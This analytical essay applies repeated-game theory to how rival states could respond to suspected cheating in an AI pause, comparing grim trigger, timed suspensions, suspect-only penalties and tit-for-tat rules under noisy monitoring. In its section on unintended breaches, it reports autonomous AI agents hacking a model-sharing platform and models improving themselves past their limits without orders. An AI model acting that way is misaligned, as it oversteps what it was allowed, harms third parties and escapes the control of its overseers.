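# Graduated versus all-or-nothing responses to suspected defection from an AI pause

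## Suspected cheating in an AI pause and what an alarm proves

An AI pause is a mutual commitment by rival states to temporarily stop developing more capable frontier AI systems. Frontier systems are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. Proponents of a pause usually believe that capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to control the resulting systems, and that no government will stop while its rival continues. Most proposals would stop only the work that makes models more capable, while allowing people to keep using existing models and researchers to keep working on safety.

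Proposals for a pause set different limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, has the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training, restricts dangerous research and tracks AI chips to check the limits. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, summarises a plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the two countries strike a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 once AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training runs take place only in audited clusters. Chips and data centres are bulky and draw a lot of power, but research is harder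 to see. A few dozen people in an ordinary office building could find a more efficient training method and leave almost nothing for a satellite to photograph. So inspectors could probably check hardware well but research badly.

Sooner or later one side will see something that looks like cheating, such as unexplained power use, an undeclared chip shipment, or a defector's story. Such evidence is an alarm, whether or not anyone has cheated. The state that sees it can end the pause at once, resume its own development for a time and then return to the pause, respond in proportion, or ask for an explanation and wait. A response rule sets in advance which response follows which kind of evidence. An all-or-nothing rule allows only full compliance or an end to the pause. Under a graduated rule, the response becomes more severe or lasts longer as the evidence gets stronger or the breach more serious.

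The drafters of a response rule must decide what evidence triggers it. The threshold could be one odd satellite picture, a finding by joint inspectors, or something as serious as a "material breach" under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The drafters must also decide how long the response lasts and how severe it is, from a formal question to full resumption of development. They can easily neglect how the pause is restored, which may matter most when the alarm was false. A compliant state has no violation to admit and no secret programme to shut down, so the rule needs to let it restore the pause by some other act, such as opening a site to inspection.

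### The temptation to cheat

Cheating on a pause has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, the standard game in which each of two players does better by breaking a deal and both end up worse off when both break it. Gan gives the four possible outcomes the following illustrative values, with state A's payoff first in each pair:

| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
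| **A advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If two states, A and B, both pause, each gets C = 2.5, and if both advance, each gets R = 1.0. If only one advances, it gets T = 3.2 and the state that pauses gets S = 0.6. Advancing therefore gets A 3.2 instead of 2.5 if B pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if B advances. A does better by advancing in either case, and so does B. Without monitoring, both advance and each gets 1.0, although each would have got 2.5 if both had paused.

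Gan sets the value of surviving at 1 and the additional value of strategic control at 4, and lets two racing states split the control equally. The probability of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a state's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each side, and a lone advance is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2. All of these inputs are assumptions. Gan writes that the values for survival and control are not based on evidence, and calls the other national values illustrative too.

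Only the ordering T > C > R > S carries over to other numbers, and even that is open to dispute. If the risk of catastrophe from a lone advance is raised to 35% and nothing else changes, T falls to 2.45, slightly below C. The temptation to cheat then disappears, and each side would pause as long as it expected the other to. So the dilemma exists only for leaders who believe they could probably control what they secretly built. Leaders who fear the technology more than they fear the rival face an easier problem, which can be solved mostly through reassurance. A pause has to hold even when leaders believe they could control the technology, which is a reason to keep Gan's ordering.

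Gan's game covers a single block of decisions that ends in a final outcome. Later sections reuse the four numbers as quarterly payoffs in an ongoing pause. A state that secretly advances then gains 0.7 for each quarter in which the other side does not respond, and loses 1.5 for each quarter of racing if the pause collapses.

### Where talks between the United States and China stand

As of December 2026, no states are known to have agreed to an AI pause, but the United States and China have agreed to hold talks and to warn each other about AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the warning system to Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Each government would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Bessent presented the system as a communication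 channel, not a treaty, and the American side kept export controls on chips out of the talks. Days later, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at the White House to set up an incident channel and a dialogue on AI, which the Americans called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The dialogue was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

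Bessent said on 10 November that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the US-China dialogue on AI, which he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, but it is doubtful that they advanced it. The Chinese account of their talks, summarised in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. However, the two sides announced no major breakthrough, and Washington had tightened its chip controls only days before. Trump then told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of their content, timing or application.

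Bessent also said that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the summit includes that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. By December the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI at Shenzhen. The two presidents evidently discussed AI in November, but there is no public sign that the dialogue held a separate session that month or in December.

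All of this falls far short of a pause, and influential people in both countries oppose one. David Sacks, a senior adviser to Trump on AI, said in September that China had "already rejected" slowing down and that nobody could check whether it kept a promise to do so. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quotes him as saying "we don't have trust and we can't verify". His reading of Chinese opinion has some support. At the Hong Kong forum that The Free Press Journal covered, Gao Wen, who sits on a national strategic advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount", though he accepted restrictions on systems that could rewrite their own goals.

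Sacks's second claim is technical, and researchers dispute it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that states could probably verify many kinds of international AI agreement without speculative advances in technology. Shih, Song and colleagues, a group that includes Chinese and Western scholars, are more cautious in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November 2026. They ask how governments can turn broad goals into claims that someone can check, and discuss three complementary approaches (oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based). They say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research and testing. Engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices these schemes need. Sacks seems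 roughly right about what the two governments could verify today, but too pessimistic about what they could verify after some years of work.

He also demands more than deterrence requires. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact can work without trust as long as each side is confident enough that the other is constrained. Gan's payoffs give one measure of how much confidence is enough. If the other side catches a secret advance in time and restarts its own programme, the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. A 32% chance of that outcome lowers the expected value of cheating to 2.5, the same as complying. But Gan assumes that every finding is true and that both sides can see it. Real monitoring would often produce false findings and findings that only one side can see, and much of the difficulty in choosing a response rule comes from these two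 problems.

### False alarms, missed detections and the value of one alarm

A false alarm is an alarm against a party that is complying, and a missed detection is a period in which a party cheats and no alarm sounds. Monitors can usually reduce one only by accepting more of the other. For example, an inspectorate might flag any data centre that draws more power than its declared work should need. If it sets the threshold low, it will flag sites with faulty cooling, but if it sets the threshold high, it will miss small secret training runs.

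Suppose, for illustration, that a state cheats in 2% of quarters, and that monitors raise an alarm in 50% of the quarters in which it cheats and 5% of those in which it complies. Over 1,000 quarters, the state would cheat in 20 and comply in 980, so the monitors would raise 10 true alarms and 49 false ones. The probability that a single alarm is true is therefore 10 in 59, or about 17%. That is more than eight times the 2% probability before the alarm, but the accused state is still probably innocent. A government that ended the pause on this evidence would be wrong about five times in six.

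Additional alarms quickly raise the probability of cheating if they are independent, meaning that a mistake in one doesn't make a mistake in the next more likely. An alarm is ten times as likely under cheating (50%) as under compliance (5%), so by Bayes' rule each independent alarm multiplies the odds of cheating by ten. The odds start at 1 to 49 and rise to 100 to 49 after two alarms, a probability of 67%, and to 1,000 to 49 after three, or 95%.

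| Alarms | Independent, 2% prior | Shared error, 2% prior | Independent, 10% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 53% |
| 2 | 67% | 20% | 92% |
| 3 | 95% | 24% | 99% |

The middle column shows what happens when the alarms share a source of error. Imagine three teams of analysts who all work from the same electricity data. The accused state has expanded a data centre to serve customers, which the pause allows, but in the data this looks like a training run. If one team misreads it, the others probably will too. Suppose that once one team has raised a false alarm, each of the others does so with a probability of 40% instead of 5%, while the chance of catching real cheating stays at 50%. Each further alarm then multiplies the odds of cheating by only 1.25. After three alarms the probability of cheating is 24%, only slightly higher than after one. If the second and third teams merely repeat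 the first, their alarms add no evidence.

The same problem arises over time. If the data centre goes on serving customers, it will trip the same sensor every quarter, so four alarms in a year may all come from one mistake. An observer wants a second kind of evidence that would fail for different reasons, such as a whistleblower programme alongside security features in the chips. Missed detections can also share a cause, since a cheater who has learned to fool one electricity meter can probably fool the others.

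If a single monitoring system has a 50% chance of detecting cheating each quarter, a state that insists on three alarms before responding will wait six quarters on average while the other state cheats. By then it may be too late to respond to a secret advance. Running several independent systems at once would shorten the wait. A quarter without an alarm gives little reassurance. It lowers the probability of cheating only from 2% to about 1.1%, because the system misses a cheater half the time.

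The chance of a false alarm also grows over time. If errors are independent and the false-alarm rate is 5% per quarter, a state that complies throughout a five-year pause has a 64% chance of setting off at least one alarm. With two compliant states, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%. The drafters of a response rule should therefore expect it to be used against an innocent party.

The conclusion depends heavily on the 2% prior. An official who starts at 10% will think cheating slightly more likely than not after the first alarm, and one who starts at 50% will put the probability at 91%. Both can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still disagree about whether to end the pause. Priors in Washington may be high. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that anxiety about losing a race to China leads people to believe selective evidence that confirms their fear, and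 to overreact to it. She is writing about the size of the American lead rather than treaty compliance, but the habit would presumably carry over. The prior also depends on the response rule. If the rule deters cheating well, cheating becomes rare and a larger share of alarms is false.

### Misperception and unintended breach

A misperception or an unintended breach can set off an alarm even when no government has decided to cheat. In a misperception, the accused state has kept the terms and the observer has the facts wrong. In an unintended breach, the state has broken the terms, but its leaders did not order it and may not know about it. For example, a company might exceed the training limit without telling anyone, or an engineer might miscount the computation used in a run.

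AI systems can act in ways that nobody instructed, a possibility that older arms control did not have to address. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* describes how a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents acting autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University who moderated the Hong Kong discussion, warned that even a model's developer might get no notice before the model breaks through its limits, The Free Press Journal reported. If a system under a pause went on improving itself without orders, its home state would be in breach before any official had made a decision.

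Unintended breaches and misperceptions need different remedies. After an unintended breach, the state can shut down the run, hand over the results and tighten its control of the company. If it finds the problem first, it can report itself. After a misperception, the accused state has nothing to stop. It can only try to prove that no secret programme exists anywhere, which is hard. Any penalty will also look to that state like an unprovoked breach by the other side. The 17% in the example counts both deliberate and unintended breaches as cheating, so the chance that the other government chose to break the deal is lower still.

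### Evidence that only one side can see

When inspectors report to both governments, each knows what the other has been told. Both can look up the agreed response, and a compliant state can see the charge and answer it. But a state that holds an intercepted message or a spy's account may be unable to show it without losing the source. The accused state knows far more about its own programmes, but it cannot tell whether the accuser has made an honest mistake or wants an excuse to resume development. When each side acts on evidence that the other cannot see, they may disagree about whether the pause is still in force.

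A dispute in September 2026 gives some idea of how this might go, although no pause was at stake. Three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of malicious campaigns to extract capabilities from American models, probably with "Chinese government awareness". China rejected the accusation as groundless, The Straits Times reported. The agencies attributed the acts to companies and only some knowledge of them to the state, so even if both governments had accepted the facts, they could still have disagreed about whether China had committed a breach or only firms in China had.

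If the incident channel comes into use, it could give an accused state a chance to explain itself before the other side responds. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that named contact points, a shared classification of incidents and emergency procedures would help to clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. At the Hong Kong forum, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategies, urged the two governments to align their definitions of an AI accident and decide which incidents they must report, according to The Free Press Journal. Earlier direct lines between the two countries have not always worked. In 1999, after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

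## Ending the pause for good or suspending it for a time

Under grim trigger, the harshest response rule, each state keeps the pause until the first alarm and then develops AI freely forever. In a single round of Gan's game, both states would advance. But a pause lasts many quarters, so what a state does now can change what its rival does later. Grim trigger is meant to deter cheating through the threat of ending the pause permanently.

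How well the threat deters defection depends on how much governments care about the future. Suppose a payoff next quarter counts for 95% as much as the same payoff today, so the discount factor, δ, is 0.95. This factor reflects both impatience and the chance that the pause ends for an unrelated reason, such as a change of government.

Suppose first that monitors catch every breach and never raise a false alarm. A state that cheats gains 0.7 for one quarter. Then the alarm sounds, both sides race, and it loses 1.5 in every later quarter. A loss of 1 in each quarter from the next one onward is worth 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + … = 19 today, so the cheater gives up 19 × 1.5 = 28.5 to gain 0.7. Even a very impatient government would refuse to cheat, because the gain and the loss are equal only when 0.7 = 1.5 × δ/(1 − δ), which puts δ at about 0.32.

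The threat is also credible, because once the rival races, a state gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by pausing. With perfect monitoring, nobody cheats, so nobody has to carry out the threat and the severity of grim trigger does no harm.

### Grim trigger with false alarms

Now let monitors make mistakes. To keep the algebra short, suppose there is one alarm for the whole pause and both governments hear it. It sounds with probability f = 5% in a quarter when both states comply, and with probability d = 50% when one of them cheats. (If each state had its own alarm, as in the earlier example, false alarms would come almost twice as often.)

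Under grim trigger, a pause that both sides keep has a 5% chance of ending by mistake each quarter. It lasts 1/0.05 = 20 quarters on average and has a 36% chance of lasting five years.

Let V be the average payoff per quarter to a state under the rule, with later quarters discounted. This quarter has a weight of 1 − δ = 0.05 and the future has a weight of 0.95. With probability 95% no alarm sounds and the state faces the same prospect again. With probability 5% it gets 1.0 from then on. So

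V = 0.05 × 2.5 + 0.95 × (0.95 × V + 0.05 × 1.0),

which gives V = 0.1725/0.0975 = 1.77. A pause without noise is worth 2.5 and a permanent race is worth 1.0, so false alarms destroy about half of what the pause was meant to gain.

Grim trigger still deters cheating. Cheating raises the chance of an alarm from 5% to 50%, and a state loses 0.77 a quarter if the pause ends for good. The expected loss from one quarter of cheating is therefore 0.45 × 19 × 0.77 = 6.6, more than nine times the gain. But this penalty is far larger than deterrence requires, and the states also suffer it whenever a sensor fails.

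### Suspending the pause

Economists studying cartels met the same problem. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that agree to restrict output but can see only the market price, not how much the others produce. A low price may mean that a member has secretly produced more than its share, or just that customers are buying less. The firms agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume the cartel.

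In this model no firm ever cheats, because the prospect of a price war makes cheating unprofitable. Every firm can work this out, so when the price falls they all know that weak demand is the cause. They start a price war anyway, because otherwise members would learn that a low price has no consequences, and cheating would become profitable. The war helps hold the cartel together, though an observer might conclude from it that the cartel has collapsed.

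Green and Porter thought that the American railway cartel of the 1880s worked roughly like this. In a worked example with numbers close to Porter's estimates for the railways, a fall in demand sets off a ten-week price war about once a year, so the cartel spends a fifth of its time in price wars even though no member cheats.

The equivalent for an AI pause is temporary suspension: after an alarm both states resume development for a fixed number of quarters, then return to the pause. It should be just long enough to deter. Over a suspension of N quarters the weights on the future add up to 1 − δᴺ, so the value of the rule is

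V = R + (1 − δ)(C − R) / [1 − δ + δf(1 − δᴺ)].

If the suspension lasts one quarter, V is 2.43. A state loses V − 1.0 in each suspended quarter, so a cheater's expected loss is 0.45 × 0.95 × 1.43 = 0.61. That is less than the 0.7 it gains, so one quarter is too short to deter cheating. If the suspension lasts two quarters, V is 2.37 and the expected loss is 0.45 × (0.95 + 0.95²) × 1.37 = 1.14, which is enough to deter it. Cheating for several quarters in a row does no better, because each further quarter of cheating brings the same net expected loss.

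| Length of response | Value if both comply | Expected cost of cheating for a quarter (gain: 0.7) | Lowest detection rate that deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 2.43 | 0.61 | 56% |
| Two quarters | 2.37 | 1.14 | 33% |
| One year | 2.28 | 2.02 | 21% |
| Five years | 1.93 | 5.11 | 11% |
| For good | 1.77 | 6.58 | 10% |

The last column contains the best argument for long suspensions. If monitors catch a cheater in only one quarter out of eight, a suspension of two quarters or even a year will not deter cheating, but a much longer one will. Short suspensions are enough for governments that trust their monitoring. Governments that don't will want long ones, even though these do more harm when an alarm is false.

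Suspension might not work as well between states as it does in the model, for two reasons. First, Green and Porter assume an industry that stays the same over time, so after each price war the firms start again from where they were. Two quarters of racing between AI developers would leave both sides with more capable systems and perhaps one side with a lead. The pause would then resume from a more dangerous point, if the leader agreed to resume it at all. The figure of 2.37 does not account for this, or for the possibility that a secret advance ends the game before anyone can respond. Second, the firms in the model all see the same price. If one government suspends the pause on evidence that it cannot share, the other has no reason to expect the pause to resume on schedule.

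### The cost that noise imposes

Even a perfectly chosen suspension wastes something. Let X be the total cost to each state of whatever follows an alarm, valued in the quarter when the alarm sounds. Cheating raises the chance of paying X from f to d, so deterrence requires (d − f)X to be at least T − C. A compliant state still expects to pay fX each quarter because of false alarms. The smallest X that deters is 0.7/0.45 = 1.56, and at that level the expected waste is 0.05 × 1.56 = 0.08 a quarter. Writing L for the ratio d/f, the most that the pause can be worth is

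C − (T − C)/(L − 1) = 2.5 − 0.7/9 = 2.42.

This limit comes from Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*. It applies to rules that treat both states alike and act on each quarter's evidence as it arrives. Wolitzky (2024), in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, derives the same limit for two partners who may each shirk, and points out that it doesn't depend on the discount factor. More patient governments can use milder responses relative to the future at stake, but they also care more about what each response destroys, and the two effects cancel. Only better evidence raises the limit. If monitors halved the false-alarm rate and still caught half of all cheating, L would be 20 and the limit would rise to 2.46.

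A suspension of about three and a half months would reach the 2.42, if drafters could set the length that finely. Wolitzky describes another rule that reaches it, a "tolerant" grim trigger, in which a public lottery after each alarm determines whether the pause survives. With these payoffs, each lottery would have a 5.8% chance of ending the pause for good. The two rules are equivalent in theory, though it is hard to imagine a government giving up a pause because of a lottery. The 5.8% will matter again below, because a threat that people only half believe works in much the same way.

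### Pooling evidence over several quarters

If only better evidence can raise the limit, one way to get it is to wait. Abreu and colleagues found that when players are patient and monitoring is noisy, a shorter delay in reporting makes cooperation harder, although it always helps when monitoring is perfect. A longer delay helps under noisy monitoring because one response at the end of the period can deter cheating throughout it, and that response can be based on a pattern of alarms that honest states almost never produce.

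A rule could respond only when alarms sound in both quarters of a half-year. If errors are independent, two compliant states set off a double alarm with probability 0.05² = 0.25%, or once in 200 years on average. A state that cheats in both quarters sets one off with probability 25%. L rises from 10 to 100, and by the formula the value of the pause would be 2.49.

But the formula covers only a state that cheats for the whole half-year. A state that cheats in one quarter and complies in the other raises the probability of a double alarm from 0.25% to only 2.5%. Even if a double alarm ended the pause for good, the state would expect to lose only about 0.6 by cheating for that quarter, and it would gain 0.7. So with 50% detection, the rule can't deter this cheating. With 60% detection it barely can, and the pause is then worth 2.47, compared with at most 2.44 under a rule that acts on single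 alarms.

The rule also needs secrecy. If both governments learn in March that the first quarter was quiet, they know that no alarm before July can trigger a response, so either can cheat until then without risk. The inspectors would have to keep their results sealed for six months. They are unlikely to manage this while one government suspects the other of cheating, and the gain may not justify the effort. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, studied arrangements in which a mediator sees the evidence privately and commits to a plan. They found that, where the evidence can distinguish one player's deviations from another's, as players become more patient, losses under these arrangements shrink no faster in order of magnitude than under rules based on public evidence.

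Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, took pooling further. In the model, an employer can see whether each task succeeds but not how hard the agent works. The employer pays a fixed wage for a long review phase and then counts the successes. If the total falls short of a quota, set low enough to allow for some bad luck, a penalty phase follows before the next review begins. When reviews are long enough, an honest agent almost never fails one. If both parties are also patient enough, they do almost as well as they would if the employer could observe effort directly.

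For an AI pause, a review might cover five years (20 quarters) and fail any state that set off five or more alarms. With independent errors, two honest states would fail about 0.3% of reviews, and a state that cheated throughout would fail more than 99% of them. But a state that cheated for only the first year would fail about 10%. It would gain 2.6 by cheating and expect to lose about 1.0, even if a failed review ended the pause for good, because the loss would come so late. Radner acknowledges that reliable evidence takes time to collect, and that a distant penalty deters an agent less the more it discounts the future. His result needs a discount factor close to 1, and 0.95 a quarter isn't close enough for a five-year review.

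Waiting for a second alarm also delays the response. Under the half-year rule, a state that cheats all the time goes two years on average before a double alarm, compared with two quarters before a single one. The benefit of waiting also depends on errors being independent. If a busy data centre that has tripped the sensor once has a 40% chance of tripping it again, two honest states produce double alarms 2% of the time, and L is 12.5 instead of 100.

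Both of the older models allow a graduated response. Radner noticed that an agent too far behind the quota to catch up has no reason to keep trying, and suggested making the penalty phase longer as the shortfall grows. In a footnote, Green and Porter allow for a price war whose length depends on how far the price has fallen. For a pause, this would mean a short suspension after a weak alarm and a long one after several. Unlike the double-alarm rule, this would keep some deterrence in every quarter.

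### Penalties on the suspect alone

Under every rule so far, an alarm leads to a race that hurts both states. That is unavoidable if the alarm does not show who cheated. Suppose 20,000 AI chips disappear from a factory in a third country, and either state could have taken them. If the two had agreed that A pays B after such an alarm, A would have less reason to cheat but B would have more, since B would profit whenever the alarm sounded. Wolitzky uses this argument to explain why partners who share a single signal of their joint effort can discipline each other only by destroying value.

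Evidence that points to one state changes this. In *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) proved that sufficiently patient players can reach essentially any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the others could hold them to. This is true however noisy the evidence is, provided that no deviation by one player produces the same pattern of public evidence as a deviation by another. Power readings from a named data centre in Nevada or Guizhou would probably meet this condition, but a drop in the world supply of chips would not.

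Suppose, then, that each state has its own alarm, with the same 5% and 50% rates, and pays the other 1.56 whenever its alarm sounds. Cheating raises the chance of paying by 45 percentage points, for an expected cost of 0.7, which just cancels the gain. A slightly higher payment would make cheating a net loss. Honest states pay each other equally often, so the payments cancel out over time and the pause keeps its full value of 2.5. If the suspect instead takes a loss that benefits nobody, such as shutting a data centre for some months, each state loses 0.08 a quarter to false alarms and the pause is worth 2.42. If an alarm against either state leads both to race for the shortest time that deters cheating, the pause is worth 2.34.

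A suspect that refuses to pay would have to face a harsher penalty, and grim trigger can provide one. In Wolitzky's example, cooperation ends for good if a partner fails to make a payment it owes. Monitors may misread a power meter, but everyone can see whether a state has made a payment or opened a site for inspection. The drafters could therefore attach a mild penalty to the error-prone alarm and end the pause for good only after an open refusal, where false alarms should be rare. Refusing would spare a state a loss of 1.56 but lead to a loss of 28.5.

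One nuclear power could compensate another with money, part of a quota of computing power, or time. In the last case, the accuser resumes development for a quarter while the suspect stays paused. In Gan's numbers, the accuser then gets 3.2 and the suspect 0.6, a total of 3.8. Two pausing states get a total of 5.0 and two racing states get 2.0, so compared with a mutual pause, a one-sided quarter loses 1.2 and a race loses 3.0.

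Any such compensation gives each government a motive to accuse the other. If China may resume development whenever American meters give anomalous readings, its analysts will look very hard for anomalies. The theorem assumes public evidence that no player can fake, which for a pause would require inspectors whom neither side controls. Penalties that benefit nobody avoid the problem, at a loss of 0.08 a quarter. They may also be easier to accept for a state that knows it is innocent, as most suspects would be. Admitting inspectors is unpleasant, but watching a rival train new models while one's own laboratories are idle would be worse, and I doubt that either government could defend it at home.

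### Would governments carry out the threat?

The threat of a suspension can't deter cheating if the two governments are expected to call it off after every alarm. Yet once an alarm has sounded and a two-quarter suspension is due to start the next day, both would be better off skipping it, by about 2.7 each in discounted payoffs. Each may also think that the alarm was probably false, and they can simply agree to ignore it.

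Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, turned this into a general objection. A threat may be implausible if carrying it out also hurts the punisher, because the players can negotiate their way out of the punishment after a defection. They call an agreement weakly renegotiation-proof if the players would never all prefer to switch to another continuation that it allows. In many games this requirement strictly limits how much cooperation the players can sustain. Grim trigger and the suspension in Green and Porter's model both fail the test, because everyone would be better off going straight back to cooperation.

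A penalty that falls only on the suspect can be renegotiation-proof. If the accuser gets 3.2 during the penalty while the suspect gets 0.6, the accuser has no reason to end the penalty early and return to 2.5. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, showed that in almost all two-player games with a finite number of moves, patient enough players have an efficient agreement that is weakly renegotiation-proof. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) later found a mistaken step in one of Farrell and Maskin's proofs and repaired it under slightly more demanding conditions. But these results assume that players can see each other's past moves, which the parties to an AI pause cannot do. How to model renegotiation is also unsettled. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* describes it as a longstanding challenge and offers another definition, under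 which renegotiation-proof outcomes always exist.

A simpler reply is that a threat can deter without being certain. With the numbers used here, a two-quarter suspension deters a would-be cheater who thinks it is at least 59% likely to happen. For a one-year suspension the figure is 31%, and for grim trigger it is 5.8%, the same as in the lottery. Real governments give plenty of grounds for such beliefs. After an alarm, a president may be angry or face a legislature that wants a response. Forgiveness looks irresistible in the model because everyone knows that nobody cheated. Real governments could not be so sure, and talks to cancel a suspension could easily fail for that reason alone.

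This reply seems to favour grim trigger, since a 6% chance is easy to believe in. But drafters can't choose how likely their successors are to carry out a threat, so they should also consider what happens if that likelihood is higher than deterrence requires. If governments always carry out a two-quarter suspension, the value of the pause falls from 2.42 to 2.37. If they always carry out grim trigger, it falls to 1.77, and even at a 50% chance it is only 2.02. The two-quarter suspension is more likely to fail for lack of credibility, but it does much less damage if carried out. A one-year suspension lies between the two. It deters even if a cheater expects it to be waived two times in three, and the pause is still worth 2.28 if the suspension is never waived.

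## Tit-for-tat and how much to forgive

A state playing tit-for-tat starts by pausing, then does each quarter what the other side appeared to do the quarter before. A temporary suspension applies to both states and runs its full length, but under tit-for-tat one state retaliates against the other and stops as soon as the other appears to pause again. The rule became famous around 1980, when the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments in which programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat won those tournaments, in which the programs always had correct information about each other's moves.

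With perfect monitoring, the rule also works well on Gan's payoffs. A state that cheats for one quarter gains 0.7. In the next quarter the other side advances, and the cheater, which has gone back to pausing, gets 0.6 instead of 2.5. At a discount factor of 0.95, that loss has a present value of 1.8, more than twice the gain. The pause resumes after one quarter of retaliation, provided that the cheater does not retaliate in turn.

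### How a false alarm starts a feud

Suppose that both states follow tit-for-tat and that A wrongly concludes that B advanced in the first quarter.

| Quarter | A | B | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pauses | pauses | A misreads B's pause as an advance |
| 2 | advances | pauses | A answers the imagined breach |
| 3 | pauses | advances | B answers A's advance, and A answers B's pause |
| 4 | advances | pauses | A answers B's advance, and B answers A's pause |
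| 5 | pauses | advances | As in quarter 3 |

Each state now alternates between 3.2 and 0.6, averaging 1.9 instead of 2.5. Each government believes it is only responding to the other, so neither sees a reason to stop first.

Only another mistake can break the pattern. If B misreads A's second-quarter advance as a pause, both states pause in the third quarter and keep pausing. If A instead misreads B's second-quarter pause as an advance, both advance in the third quarter and keep advancing until one of them mistakes an advance for a pause.

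Suppose monitors make each kind of mistake with probability e. If a state advances in a share x of quarters, its rival advances in the following quarter with probability (1 − e)x + e(1 − x). In the long run this must also equal x, so x must be one half. The two states' moves in any given quarter are also independent, because each depends on a separate chain of earlier moves (A's move depends on B's last move, which depends on A's move before that, and so on). Each of the four combinations therefore occurs 25% of the time, and each state averages (3.2 + 2.5 + 1.0 + 0.6)/4 = 1.825.

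The answer does not depend on the error rate. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, wrote that the performance of tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise. But the decline takes longer when errors are rare. Two states that start out pausing would average 2.40 over a five-year pause if their monitors erred 1% of the time, and 2.13 if they erred 5% of the time. The feud therefore does only modest damage in a short pause with very good monitors.

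Real monitors are unlikely to err equally in both directions. In the running example, the false-alarm rate is 5%, but monitors miss half of all advances. Those misses cut feuds short, because a state often fails to notice an advance it would otherwise retaliate against. In the long run, each state would then advance in only one of every eleven quarters, and the pause would be worth 2.39. Signorino (1996), in *Simulating International Cooperation under Uncertainty*, found a similar effect in simulations of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which he applied to international security and trade. Errors in the cooperative direction let forgiving strategies escape perpetual defection and badly timed retaliation, but also open them to exploitation.

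It would be unwise to rely on this. Monitors might miss a secret training run, but a government that resumes development in answer to an alarm would presumably announce it, so false alarms would be the only errors left during a feud. The first false alarm would start the two states taking turns retaliating, and a later one would turn this into a permanent race. At a 5% false-alarm rate, two innocent states would reach that point after about 30 quarters on average. Announcing responses therefore makes strict tit-for-tat worse, unless both sides have agreed not to retaliate against an announced response.

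### Rules that end the feud

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, list three ways of dealing with noise. Players can add generosity to tit-for-tat, add contrition to it, or switch to Pavlov, also called win-stay lose-shift. A simpler repair is tit-for-two-tats, which responds only after two apparent breaches in a row.

A state playing generous tit-for-tat ignores a fixed share of apparent breaches, chosen at random. Under contrite tit-for-tat, states keep track of who is in the wrong, and a state that has breached without provocation accepts one round of retaliation without hitting back. Under win-stay, lose-shift, a state pauses if both sides did the same thing in the last quarter and advances if they did different things.

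| Rule | After A misreads B | After B breaches by accident and knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Endless alternation | Endless alternation |
| Tit-for-two-tats | No response | No response |
| Generous tit-for-tat | Alternation that soon dies out | Alternation that soon dies out |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | Endless alternation | A advances for one quarter, then both pause |
| Win-stay lose-shift | A advances alone, both race for a quarter, then both pause | Both race for a quarter, then both pause |

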